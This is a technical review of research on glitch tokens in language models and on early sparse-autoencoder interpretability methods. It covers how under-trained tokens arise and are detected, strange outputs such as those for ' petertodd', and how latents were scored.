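Many of the strings do come from text that a developer might filter out. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " Smartstocks" are the names of Reddit users who posted heavily in a forum where members count upwards together. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "inventoryQuantity" come from the code of online shops. "ForgeModLoader" appears in logs from the game Minecraft, and "SpaceEngineers" in logs from the game Space Engineers. Such pages repeat a string often enough for it to become a token, but contain little ordinary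 prose.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024), of the AI company Cohere, traced some tokens to their exact source. They examined StarCoder2, a family of models for programming whose tokenizer data is public. Several long tokens of mock Latin came from a single document that illustrates how long a Java variable name can be. Swiss German words such as "Ostschwizertütsch" came from one file of solutions to a word game. A single document can therefore put a string into the vocabulary, whether or not the string is useful to the model.

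### Why an unseen token leaves a mark in the weights

Land and Bartolo's main contribution was a way to find under-trained tokens without knowing the training data. The method relies on how training affects a token's embedding and its row in the unembedding matrix.

Every prediction affects the whole unembedding. In the simplest form of training, each prediction changes the row u(v) of token v by

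change in u(v) = η · (y(v) − p(v)) · h

where h is the model's final vector, p(v) is the probability that the model gave the token, y(v) is 1 if the token was correct and 0 if it was not, and η sets the size of the step. For a token that never occurs, y(v) is always 0, so each step pushes its row away from h. The same vectors push all the absent tokens, so their rows end up pointing in similar directions.

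To use this, Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later. They then compare every other row with this average:

distance(v) = 1 − cosine similarity of u(v) and the average unused row

A small distance suggests that the model has rarely or never seen the token.

A second indicator, the length of a token's embedding, needs no such reference. Training changes a token's embedding only when the token occurs in the input, except that weight decay may keep shrinking it. An absent token's embedding therefore shrinks towards zero or stays near its small starting value. This indicator works only if a model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both, so Land and Bartolo had to use the first indicator.

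Two versions of the open language model OLMo support this account of embeddings. The embeddings of unseen tokens were close to zero in version 1.7, which was trained with weight decay, but not in version 1, which was trained without it.

The indicators only rank tokens by how likely they are to be under-trained, so Land and Bartolo also tested how the models handle the top-ranked 2 per cent of each vocabulary. They used three prompts that make a normal token very likely, such as one in which a device copies the same string about 20 times. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent in all three prompts.

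### The match with training counts

OLMo's developers also provided counts of how often each token occurred in training, which OpenAI has not done for its models. In version 1.7, all the indicators correlated strongly with these counts, for common tokens as well as rare ones.

Land and Bartolo then ran the behavioural test on all 49,575 suitable tokens in OLMo's vocabulary. Only 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 that the embedding indicator ranked as most likely to be under-trained. This is much better evidence for the 2023 explanation than how the strings look, and it comes from researchers who had no part in the discovery.

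Models that share a tokenizer but not their training text provide another check:

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 49 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo 1.7 | 178 |

GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer on the dataset they used to train the model, and hardly any of its tokens failed. OLMo used the same tokenizer with different training text and had about 18 times as many failures, though its figure varies slightly with the choice of indicator. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as a glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. Whether a token is a glitch token therefore depends on both the vocabulary and the model.

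Land and Bartolo typically found severe under-training in 0.1 to 1 per cent of a model's vocabulary. This estimate is conservative because they tested only 2 per cent of each vocabulary and set a strict threshold. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens tested failed, so a wider search would probably have found more.

Tokenizer vocabularies also helped predict failures in models whose weights were not public. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share much of their tokenizer with open models, and both mishandled many of the tokens that had failed in those models. Some suspicious fragments from Claude 2's tokenizer caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different tokenizer.

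How rarely a token appeared in training doesn't explain every failure to repeat it. Google's Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed glitch tokens and Gemma 7B only 800, although they share a vocabulary, so a model's size or the length of its training may matter too. Another model, Jamba, gave the marker for the start of a text a probability of about one in 100 million, although the marker clearly occurred in training. Jamba had learned to process the marker as input but never had to produce it.

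### Fragments inside longer tokens

Filtered web pages can't explain " practition", which appeared on the 2023 list but belongs to an ordinary English word. In 2024 Lao Mein, in the forum post *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, searched for it in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The token turned out to be a leftover from merging, like "ca" in the example above:

| Fragment | Occurrences | Longer token | Occurrences |
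|---|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 13 | " practitioner" | 9,942 |
| "ortunately" | 14 | "fortunately" | 4,329 |
| " volunte" | 34 | " volunteer" | 20,037 |
| " behavi" | 65 | " behaviour" | 20,497 |

The word "practitioner" is common, but the tokenizer almost always encodes it as the longer token " practitioner", so the fragment " practition" appears only in misspellings, broken lines and rare forms such as "practitioning". *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, a short forum post with the same examples, reports that " practition" and "ortunately" caused glitches in GPT-2 while the others mostly did not. The post suggests a threshold of about 15 occurrences. A handful of tokens can't establish such a threshold, but the under-training explanation does predict that rarer tokens are more likely to cause glitches.

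The vocabulary alone is often enough to identify these fragments. Tokens are numbered in the order of the merges, so a fragment that hardly occurs outside a longer string has a number close to that string's. For example, "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are numbers 40240, 40241 and 40242. Land and Bartolo found such fragments in many of the models they tested, and used the same idea to pick candidates in Claude 2.

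Lao Mein also doubted that developers had excluded most glitch tokens from the training data, but left the argument for a later post. Merging can make a token rare without anyone removing data, but it can't explain complete usernames, which aren't absorbed into longer tokens. " TheNitromeFan" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" both occur zero times in OpenWebText, so the best explanation for them is still that the tokenizer and the model were trained on different text. Lao Mein's doubt is about how the tokens became rare, so it doesn't affect the main claim, which is only that rare tokens fail.

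The zero count for " SolidGoldMagikarp" raises another problem, because it suggests that the token should fail in GPT-2 as well. OpenWebText may lack pages that OpenAI had. Or GPT-2 may handle the token badly without meeting the test's strict criterion for failure, since Land and Bartolo note that some tokens outside their confirmed set still cause errors.

### From one test to three

So far, "glitch token" has meant a token that a model fails to repeat. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), who are not the Othello researchers, used a wider definition. They asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters, and classed a token as a glitch if a model failed any of the three tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 entries of three vocabularies, or 4.3 per cent.

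Many of these glitch tokens are nothing like " SolidGoldMagikarp". Llama 2 13B repeated "wurden", a very common German verb form, as "werden". GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word also counted as a failure. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up more than 2 per cent of all tokens in three popular collections of instructions and conversations. These collections are not the models' main training text, but tokens that together make up this much of ordinary chat are unlikely to be rare in that text.

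The failures also varied between closely related models. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same data, but their lists of glitch tokens overlapped by only about 34 per cent. If a token's rarity in the training data were the only cause of the failures, the lists should have been much more alike.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, a paper from October 2026, applied the same three tasks to the whole vocabularies of ten open models. They counted between 11.86 and 19.5 per cent of the tokens as glitch tokens. They also reported what happens under narrower definitions:

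| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

The added tasks explain only part of the gap between these figures and Land and Bartolo's 0.1 to 1 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, 11,733 tokens fail repetition alone, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Land and Bartolo tested only the top 2 per cent of tokens, but that can't account for most of the gap. When nearly the whole vocabulary was tested in OLMo, the result was still under 0.4 per cent.

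The repetition tests differ a great deal. Land and Bartolo gave a model many copies of the string to imitate, and let a token pass if its probability reached 1 per cent in any of three prompts. Tang and colleagues asked the model to repeat the string and required an exact match, so a model that dropped a leading space could fail. Tang and colleagues also included tokens that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo left out.

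The length task is the hardest to connect with under-training. A model doesn't receive a token's letters, so it can know a word well and still miscount its letters. Between 15 and 29 per cent of the glitch tokens in the ten models failed only this task. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80 per cent of each vocabulary passes, so the failures can't simply reflect a general inability to count. That is reasonable, but a model's trouble with a particular token need not come from seeing it too rarely in training. The model's ability also matters, since the larger Llama had 15,878 glitch tokens and the smaller one, with the same vocabulary, had 22,026.

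Under-training therefore explains the severe failures well, but the wider definition also covers poor knowledge of spelling, confusion between similar words and refusals. To test whether under-training explains these too, someone would have to run the three tasks on a model such as OLMo and compare the failures with how often each token appears in its training data.

### Newer models

Glitch tokens also occur in models released after 2023. Willison (2025) drew attention to some in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which variously mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. Newer models can also inherit their vocabulary from older ones. According to OpenAI's documentation, the tokenizer for its 2025 *gpt-oss* models extends GPT-4o's tokenizer, in which Land and Bartolo had found under-trained tokens derived from Chinese advertisements.

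Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, but they did not test these models, and the sources they cite are weaker evidence than their own measurements. For GPT-6, they cite a user's report of an endless repetition loop, which could have other causes. For Claude Opus 5, they cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a forum post about the prompt "see the below" followed by a dash. The model often responds with what looks like another user's message, and the post's author suspects that it is completing an unfinished prompt. Other users reproduced the effect, but the prompt uses ordinary words and the effect doesn't point to a faulty vocabulary entry.

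For GPT-5, the evidence is Finke's *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), which draws conclusions about OpenAI's training text from the weights of gpt-oss. A commenter objected that an embedding's length depends on several factors besides token frequency. Land and Bartolo had run into the same problem with weight decay, but they could check their indicators against real token counts for OLMo.

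### Finding and repairing glitch tokens

Asking a model about every token is slow, so researchers have looked for faster methods. Li and colleagues' GlitchHunter groups tokens with similar embeddings, tests samples from the groups and searches further in those that contain glitch tokens. It needed 73 per cent fewer queries than an exhaustive search, but on average found only 63 per cent of the glitch tokens. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two later methods. GlitchProber looks for unusual attention patterns and activations in the middle layers, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's predictions most uncertain.

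Some repairs change the model, for example by editing the token's embedding, but GlitchPatch changes only the input. It replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, after testing which combination works best. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merges that produce glitch tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B this repaired 37 per cent of them but broke almost 10 per cent of the normal tokens, and the total number of glitches rose. Deleting a merge can break normal tokens because the tokenizer builds longer tokens from fragments. In Qwen, for example, deleting the merge for "rastructure" also prevents the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure".

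With individually chosen replacements, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85 per cent of the glitch tokens across the ten models, compared with 71 per cent for the best method that changes the model. In five models, the repairs also raised accuracy on more practical tasks (questions about names, exact copying and code completion) from 45 to 68 per cent for inputs containing glitch tokens.

These results suggest that the fault usually lies in the token's own entry, because the same model can often handle the same string when it is split into different tokens. This also holds under the narrower definition, since GlitchPatch repaired 82 per cent of the tokens that failed repetition. But a successful repair doesn't establish why the entry was faulty, because splitting a common word into shorter tokens may also make its letters easier to recover, even if the model has seen the word millions of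 times.

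## Claims about where glitch tokens sit and what their outputs mean

If the fault lies in a token's own entry, the numbers in that entry may reveal it. Land and Bartolo's indicators rely on this, but Rumbelow and Watkins had already proposed a simpler sign, which is that glitch tokens lie near the centroid (the average of all the embeddings). Others proposed an explanation for why models can't output these tokens, or looked for meaning in the strange text that appears instead.

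### Distance from the centroid

Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that the odd strings they kept finding had the shortest embeddings. They then measured each token's distance from the centroid. In GPT-J, nearly all of the 50 closest tokens were glitch tokens or unprintable characters. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the fifth closest, at a distance of 0.063, compared with an average of 1.003 for all tokens.

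This position explains why the same strings turned up near so many different clusters. For any token t and centroid c, averaging over all tokens x,

average of |x − t|² = |t − c|² + average of |x − c|²

The last term is the same for every t, so the token nearest the centroid is also, on average, nearest to everything else. Specialists call such tokens hubs. In GPT-J, a typical token should be about 1.42 from the others, but a token at the centroid only about 1.00. *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, Watkins's forum name, 2023) reports an average distance of 1.419 over 10 million random pairs, which agrees with the first figure.

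The claim did not carry over to other models. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, compared three:

| Model | Nearest token | Average distance | Farthest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | " attRot", 0.062 | 1.003 | an unprintable character, 1.309 |
| GPT-2 Small | " externalToEVA", 1.531 | 3.391 | "SPONSORED", 5.569 |
| GPT-2 XL | "'re", 1.099 | 1.838 | "rawdownload", 3.340 |

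In GPT-2 XL, the tokens nearest the centroid are very common ones, such as " It" and " That", and the glitch tokens tend to lie as far from it as possible. Even in GPT-2 Small, "inventoryQuantity" and "soDeliveryDate", both on the original list of glitch tokens, are among the tokens farthest from the centroid.

The discoverers later corrected the claim in a forum reply. Many glitch tokens cluster near the centroid in some models, but others appear at all distances from it, and some very common tokens, such as "advertisement", are about as close to it as the clustered glitch tokens. The discoverers thought this ruled out Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that the tokens nearest the centroid had moved least from their random starting values because training never touched them.

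Their evidence refutes the idea as a general rule, but it doesn't show how far any particular token moved. In GPT-2, a token's embedding is also its unembedding row, so it moves during training even if the token is absent from the data. GPT-J has separate matrices, so an absent token's embedding could stay where it started. However, GPT-J's centroid is about 1.72 from the origin. If embeddings started as small random values around zero, an unused token that never moved would be at least that far from the centroid, but these tokens are 0.06 away. So either these tokens shifted together, or all GPT-J embeddings, including those of unused tokens, share a common vector.

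By December 2023, Watkins was again saying that the consensus was that glitch tokens had barely moved during training. Snapshots from early in training would show whether this was true, and Rumbelow and Watkins had named them as an obvious next step.

Measurements from two other open models suggest that the tokens nearest the centroid are often unused entries, though not necessarily strange strings. According to *Pythia-1b-deduped token/centroid statistics*, the ten nearest tokens in that model are all whitespace or unprintable characters, at a distance of about 0.11 compared with an average of 1.05. *OpenLLaMa-3b token/centroid statistics* lists single characters such as "O", "Z" and "s", at 0.185 compared with 1.25. Each has a token number three above the character's byte code, so these are probably spare entries for raw bytes. The tokenizer rarely needs them because the same letters also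 have ordinary tokens.

### The output-direction test

A commenter on the original post suggested a mechanism for the failure to repeat. A model scores each token v by multiplying its final vector h with the token's unembedding row, u(v). To output token t, the obvious choice is a final vector that points along u(t). But another token may score higher even then:

u(t) · u(v) > u(t) · u(t)

Suppose the row u(t) is (1, 0) and the row u(v) is (2, 1). A final vector equal to u(t) gives t a score of 1 and v a score of 2, so the model outputs v. With that final vector, v can outscore t only if v's row is longer than t's.

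The commenter ran this test on every token in GPT-2 Small and listed those for which another token scored higher along their own direction. Many were similar to the known glitch tokens. The commenter thought that something similar had made ChatGPT answer "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", and predicted that GPT-2 Small would answer "pioneer" or "pioneers". The prediction was half right. The model could not output the listed tokens, but when the commenter always took the highest-scoring token, the model did not produce " pione", the fragment expected from the test.

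One reason may be that a model doesn't have to point its final vector along u(t). In the example, the vector (−1, −1) gives t a score of −1 and v a score of −3, so t wins. If a token's row is a weighted average of other rows, no final vector can make it win, because its score is the same average of their scores and can't exceed the highest. The test doesn't check whether a token's row is such an average. It identifies tokens that are hard to output by pointing the final vector along u(t), so it supports the general mechanism better than it supports the particular substitutions.

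"Unspeakable" was also too strong a word for many glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models three examples of repetition, then gave them 85 glitch tokens:

| Model | Glitch tokens repeated | Ordinary words repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 21% | 82% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% |

Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether being close to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat, because GPT-2 XL repeated its glitch tokens best of the three models and has them far from the centroid. Three models are too few to test this, especially since they also differ in size, training and whether they use the same matrix for input and output.

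### Embedding length in gpt-oss

Finke's September 2025 analysis of gpt-oss returned to the length of the embeddings. Weight decay should shrink an unused token's embedding at a steady rate:

length after T steps = (1 − η·λ)ᵀ · starting length

where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. All unused embeddings would shrink by the same factor and end up in a narrow group.

Finke found such a group of about 936 tokens. Their embeddings had lengths of around 2, while the longest embeddings exceeded 240. Nearly all of the group were placeholders that the developers had reserved, along with some raw bytes. These tokens plausibly went untrained, but they are not the strings that people usually call glitch tokens.

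Those strings had long embeddings. Words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites had embedding lengths of about 190 to 214, not far below the 244 of a common word such as " code". Their embeddings were also far from the average embedding, the opposite of what Rumbelow and Watkins had found in GPT-J. Yet some of the strings clearly cause glitches. When Finke asked GPT-5, which uses the same vocabulary, to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

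Finke then asked several OpenAI models to translate Chinese tokens with long embeddings, four times each. Of the 49 entries in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, which served as a control, was always right. GPT-5's correct answers suggest that those strings occurred in OpenAI's training text, which would explain why their embeddings had not shrunk. But the strings GPT-5 always got wrong had long embeddings too, and Finke had no firm explanation for them. A long embedding therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the token well, though a very short one may identify an unused token.

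Even the first half of that conclusion depends on how OpenAI trained the model. The commenter who had doubted that length reflects token frequency also pointed out that the argument assumes weight decay is applied separately from the other updates and that the model doesn't reuse its embedding matrix for output, and recommended ablations instead. Anyone can check the second assumption in the released weights, but not the first, which concerns OpenAI's training procedure.

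### " petertodd" and " Leilan"

The oddest claims are about what models write when they can't repeat a token. For *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, Watkins (2023) collected thousands of outputs from three GPT-3 models for the token " petertodd". The string is connected with a Bitcoin developer, but Watkins stressed that the post was about the token, not the person.

When told to repeat the token " petertodd" immediately, one model spelled out, letter by letter, a sentence that began "Nothing is fair". Its poems about the token were often bleak. Asked 250 times which character in the Bible was most closely related to " petertodd", it named Satan 75 times. Another GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, tended to name the priest Melchizedek, so the villainous associations did not hold across GPT-3 models.

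Some of the associations were nonetheless real, in that similar names did not produce them. Watkins compared " petertodd" with the invented name "petertogg" and with " gmaxwell", a glitch token from the name of another Bitcoin developer. These are the approximate shares of text-davinci-003's answers that mentioned AI:

| Question | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do you get when you cross it with language? | 35% | 4% | 6% |
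| What if it steered human civilisation? | almost 60% | 4% | 4% |

The same model also swapped one glitch token for another. When asked 2,000 times for a poem about " petertodd", it mentioned " Leilan" in 1,042 of them, often as a moon goddess, and " petertodd" in only 12. Other frequent replacements were " Skydragon", " Pyrrha" and " Tsukuyomi". All four names belong to characters in the Japanese mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons*, and another forum user found garbled text from the game in part of the data used to build the tokenizer.

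Watkins soon concluded that linear algebra and machine-learning theory might explain why the token caused erratic behaviour, but not why it caused this particular kind. The data don't support so strong a conclusion. A commenter on a later post offered a more ordinary explanation, that the model had encountered " Leilan" only in text from games and " petertodd" only in Bitcoin spam. In a conversation with an assistant, neither token gives the model much information, so it guesses from weak associations and the rest of the prompt. That would account for goddesses and dragons, though nobody traced the link between " petertodd" and AI to particular training text. Another commenter objected that further training of GPT-2 XL had removed the link between " petertodd" and Bitcoin but left the " Leilan" glitch intact, and suspected a deeper cause.

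A reader's test in the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp II* showed that the prompt alone can produce a grand self-description. The reader gave text-davinci-003 a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language, and asked how its creator might describe itself. The answer began "I am a powerful being". When the reader sent the same prompt without any tokens, the model introduced itself as "a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential". The reader took this as significant evidence for pareidolia, the tendency to see patterns in noise. Watkins's comparisons with similar names are better evidence because they kept the question fixed, but they show only that the token changes the answers, not that there is a hidden character or plan behind it.

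EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that GPT-3 models OpenAI had trained to follow instructions shared unusual reactions to glitch tokens with the base models they came from. These shared reactions made it possible to match several of the instruction-following models with their base models without a theory of what the outputs mean.

### The semantic void

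*Mapping the semantic void* studied the empty space between tokens instead of the tokens themselves. Watkins replaced a word's embedding in GPT-J with an artificial one and asked the model for "a typical definition". The main experiment used 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, ranging from 0.018 to about 22,000.

The definitions changed with distance from the centroid. At the centroid, GPT-J's definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". Around distance 1, where nearly all real tokens lie, the definitions also included power, states of being and the ability to do something. Between about 2 and 200, they often described small, round, flat or pointed things, and beyond about 500 they again described groups of people with something in common. In *Mapping the semantic void III*, Watkins classified the definitions of 1,000 random points in the region where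 tokens lie, and four themes accounted for 93.7 per cent of them.

Watkins suggested that the layers might form a primitive ontology, a basic scheme of the kinds of things that exist, but admitted to having "no idea" what they meant.

Readers first explained the shape of the space. Watkins had placed the tokens where two hollow shells intersect, one around the origin with a radius of about 2 and the other around the centroid with a radius of about 1. But in 4,096 dimensions, a single random cloud looks like a thin shell from any viewpoint. A cloud whose points lie about 1.003 from a centre that is itself 1.718 from the origin should have a typical distance from the origin of

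√(1.718² + 1.003²) ≈ 1.99

which is the larger shell. One reader simulated a random cloud in 1,000 dimensions and got the same apparent pair of shells. Watkins conceded that they had nothing to do with GPT-J's training.

Layer normalisation, the rescaling step between layers, may explain some of the definitions. In one reader's account, which the reader had not tested, an early attention head marks the position of the word to be defined, and a later head detects the mark. If the artificial embedding is s·e and the mark is m, the mark's share of the combined vector is roughly |m| / (s·|e|) for large s. This ratio shrinks as s grows, and rescaling preserves it, so at great distances the later head would no longer detect the mark. When the embedding is tiny, the head would detect the mark but hardly any word. In both cases the model would produce a definition with little or no information about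 the word, which would explain why it gives similar answers very near the centroid and very far from it.

Watkins replied with a good counterexample. When prompted to define an empty pair of quotation marks, with no artificial embedding, GPT-J still answered "a person who is a member of a group". Someone with access to the GPT-4 base model got a similar result. So rescaling an extreme embedding can't be the whole explanation. But the result also weakens the idea that the answers map a region of the embedding space, because the model gives one even when there is no point in that space to define. A default completion for a missing noun would explain both cases.

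The prompt also affects the definitions. When Watkins began with "According to the dictionary" instead, about 90 per cent of the definitions close to the centroid became "'to be' or 'to become'", so group membership is not a fixed meaning of that region. Another reader blamed always choosing the most likely next word, which can build a very specific phrase through predictable steps. For instance, "Church" is an obvious continuation of "a member of the".

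Watkins later found many of the same phrases, including several about people who are not members of particular churches, in fifteen other open models. The outputs are therefore reproducible and not peculiar to GPT-J. The ontology remains a suggestion. The replies explain much of the pattern without it, but they don't explain the outputs about small round things.

### What the loss of GPT-3 leaves untestable

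Researchers can still repeat the experiments on GPT-2, GPT-J and the other open models, but not those on GPT-3, which produced the most striking outputs. OpenAI shut down all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. It had never released their embeddings, so outsiders could not measure where " petertodd" lay or run the output-direction test on it. Watkins's evidence that the semantic void extends to GPT-3 was indirect. When asked to define glitch tokens, the model gave answers such as "a person who is not a member of a particular group".

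Some of the outputs had changed even before the shutdown. *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (Watkins, 2024) reports that in early 2023 one GPT-3 model answered every request to repeat the token "?????-?????-" with the same insult. By the end of the year it did so in only about 3 per cent of attempts and otherwise repeated the token correctly. Watkins suspected further training, but OpenAI had not explained the change. ChatGPT had stopped mishandling the original tokens on about 14 February 2023. Watkins first thought this was a fix, but later thought it more likely that OpenAI had switched ChatGPT to a model with a different vocabulary, in which " SolidGoldMagikarp" was no longer a single token.

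## Early sparse autoencoder features and the scores that supported them

There is no list of the concepts a language model represents in its layers that people could check one by one, as they can with the tokens in its vocabulary. The model's neurons don't readily provide one, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

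### Superposition

The usual explanation is superposition, a hypothesis that researchers at Anthropic studied in 2022. A layer may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, which is a particular combination of neurons. Only *n* directions can be at right angles to each other in *n* dimensions, so with more than *n* features, some directions overlap and reading one feature picks up traces of others. This does little harm if only a few features are active at once.

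Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, A, B and C, with directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is active, with strength 2, the neurons' values are (2, 0). The dot products of this vector with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so setting negative values to zero leaves only A, at the right strength. If A and B are both active with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features still show up, but at half their strength. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and both neurons' values are zero. Neither neuron represents a single feature, since the first neuron's value changes with all three and the second's changes with B and C.

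Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They illustrate the reason with a single on-off neuron that helps to predict four equally likely tokens, each signalled by its own feature. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the average is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

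### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features' directions from the activations alone. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, an encoder turns the activation vector x into a list of latent activities c, and a decoder turns c back into an approximation of x:

c = ReLU(M·x + b)

x̂ = Mᵀ·c

Each row of the matrix M is the direction of one latent, and b sets how strong a signal must be to activate it. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

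loss = |x − x̂|² + α · (sum of the activities in c)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by α, which pushes the network to use few latents at a time. Every row of M has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions, without using fewer latents.

In the example with two neurons, let the rows of M be A, B and C, with b = 0 and α = 0.1. The activations (2, 0) then give c = (2, 0, 0) and a perfect reconstruction, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.2. If the three rows point in the opposite directions, the same activations give c = (0, 1, 1) and the reconstruction (1, 0). The loss is then 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so minimizing the loss would favor the true directions.

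A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active latents. Its loss doesn't measure meaning or how the model uses those activations, but researchers hoped that the directions it learned would also be the features the model uses.

### The 2022 interim report

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tested this hope on artificial data, in an interim report called *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew random directions to serve as the true features, twice as many as there were dimensions, and added up a few at a time to imitate activations. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They measured recovery by the mean max cosine similarity:

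MMCS = average, over the true features, of the highest cosine similarity with any latent's direction

A value of 1 means that the autoencoder found every feature. The value was close to 1 across an almost tenfold range of penalties, and for dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as there were features. But with too weak a penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the data well without finding the features, so researchers knew from the start that good reconstruction was weak evidence of feature recovery.

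The Conjecture team also tried the method on MLP activations from a small six-layer language model. The results looked so different from those on artificial data that the team could not tell whether the autoencoder had found real features. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the results against, so any claim to have found them needs some other measure.

### The auto-interpretation scores of 2023

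Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They scored latents with a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons, in which one language model describes a latent and another tests the description.

They recorded each latent's activity on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens and rescaled it to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 described the latent based on five of the 20 fragments with the highest activity. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activity at each token in ten other fragments, five with high activity and five chosen at random. The auto-interpretation score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

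The scores varied widely. GPT-4 described one of the first five latents in layer 1 as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, and that description scored 0.55. Its descriptions of two others scored lower: "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than a description with no predictive value.

On average, latents in the early layers scored far higher than random directions, the stream's own coordinates, or directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). Their lead shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the latents had almost no advantage in the last layer. Scoring on random fragments alone lowered all the scores but left the latents ahead, especially in the early layers.

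The residual stream's coordinates did no better than random directions, as expected, since little in a transformer favors aligning features with them. Outperforming these coordinates therefore doesn't show that sparse autoencoder latents outperform neurons. In MLPs, which do have neurons, Cunningham and colleagues found many latents that were easier to interpret than neurons, but also many that were never active.

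### The causal test

An auto-interpretation score describes when a latent is active, but not what it does. Cunningham and colleagues tested the second point on sentences like the one about Ruth and Omar, where the model has to supply the right name. They applied activation patching to Pythia-410M, moving its activations on one sentence towards those on a copy with a different name, but only along selected latents:

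x′ = x + Σ (c̄ᵢ − cᵢ) · fᵢ

Here cᵢ and c̄ᵢ are the activities of latent *i* in the two runs, and fᵢ is its direction. In layer 11, changing a few latents brought the model's predictions closer to those for the other name than changing the same number of PCA directions did, and with smaller edits. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

This is better evidence that latents affect the model's output than any description of them, but it covers one task, and the main comparison is with PCA. Removing individual latents also had sensible effects. For example, removing one that was active on certain apostrophes mainly lowered the logit of a following "s".

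The autoencoders also lost information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, meaning that the probability it typically assigned to the correct token fell from about 1 in 25 to 1 in 40.

Anthropic published a parallel result on 4 October 2023. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They examined 4,096 latents closely and likewise concluded that latents are easier to interpret than the model's neurons. They also looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found none satisfactory.

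### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

If a high score shows that an autoencoder has found what a model learned, an autoencoder trained on a model that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with two versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, one of which kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

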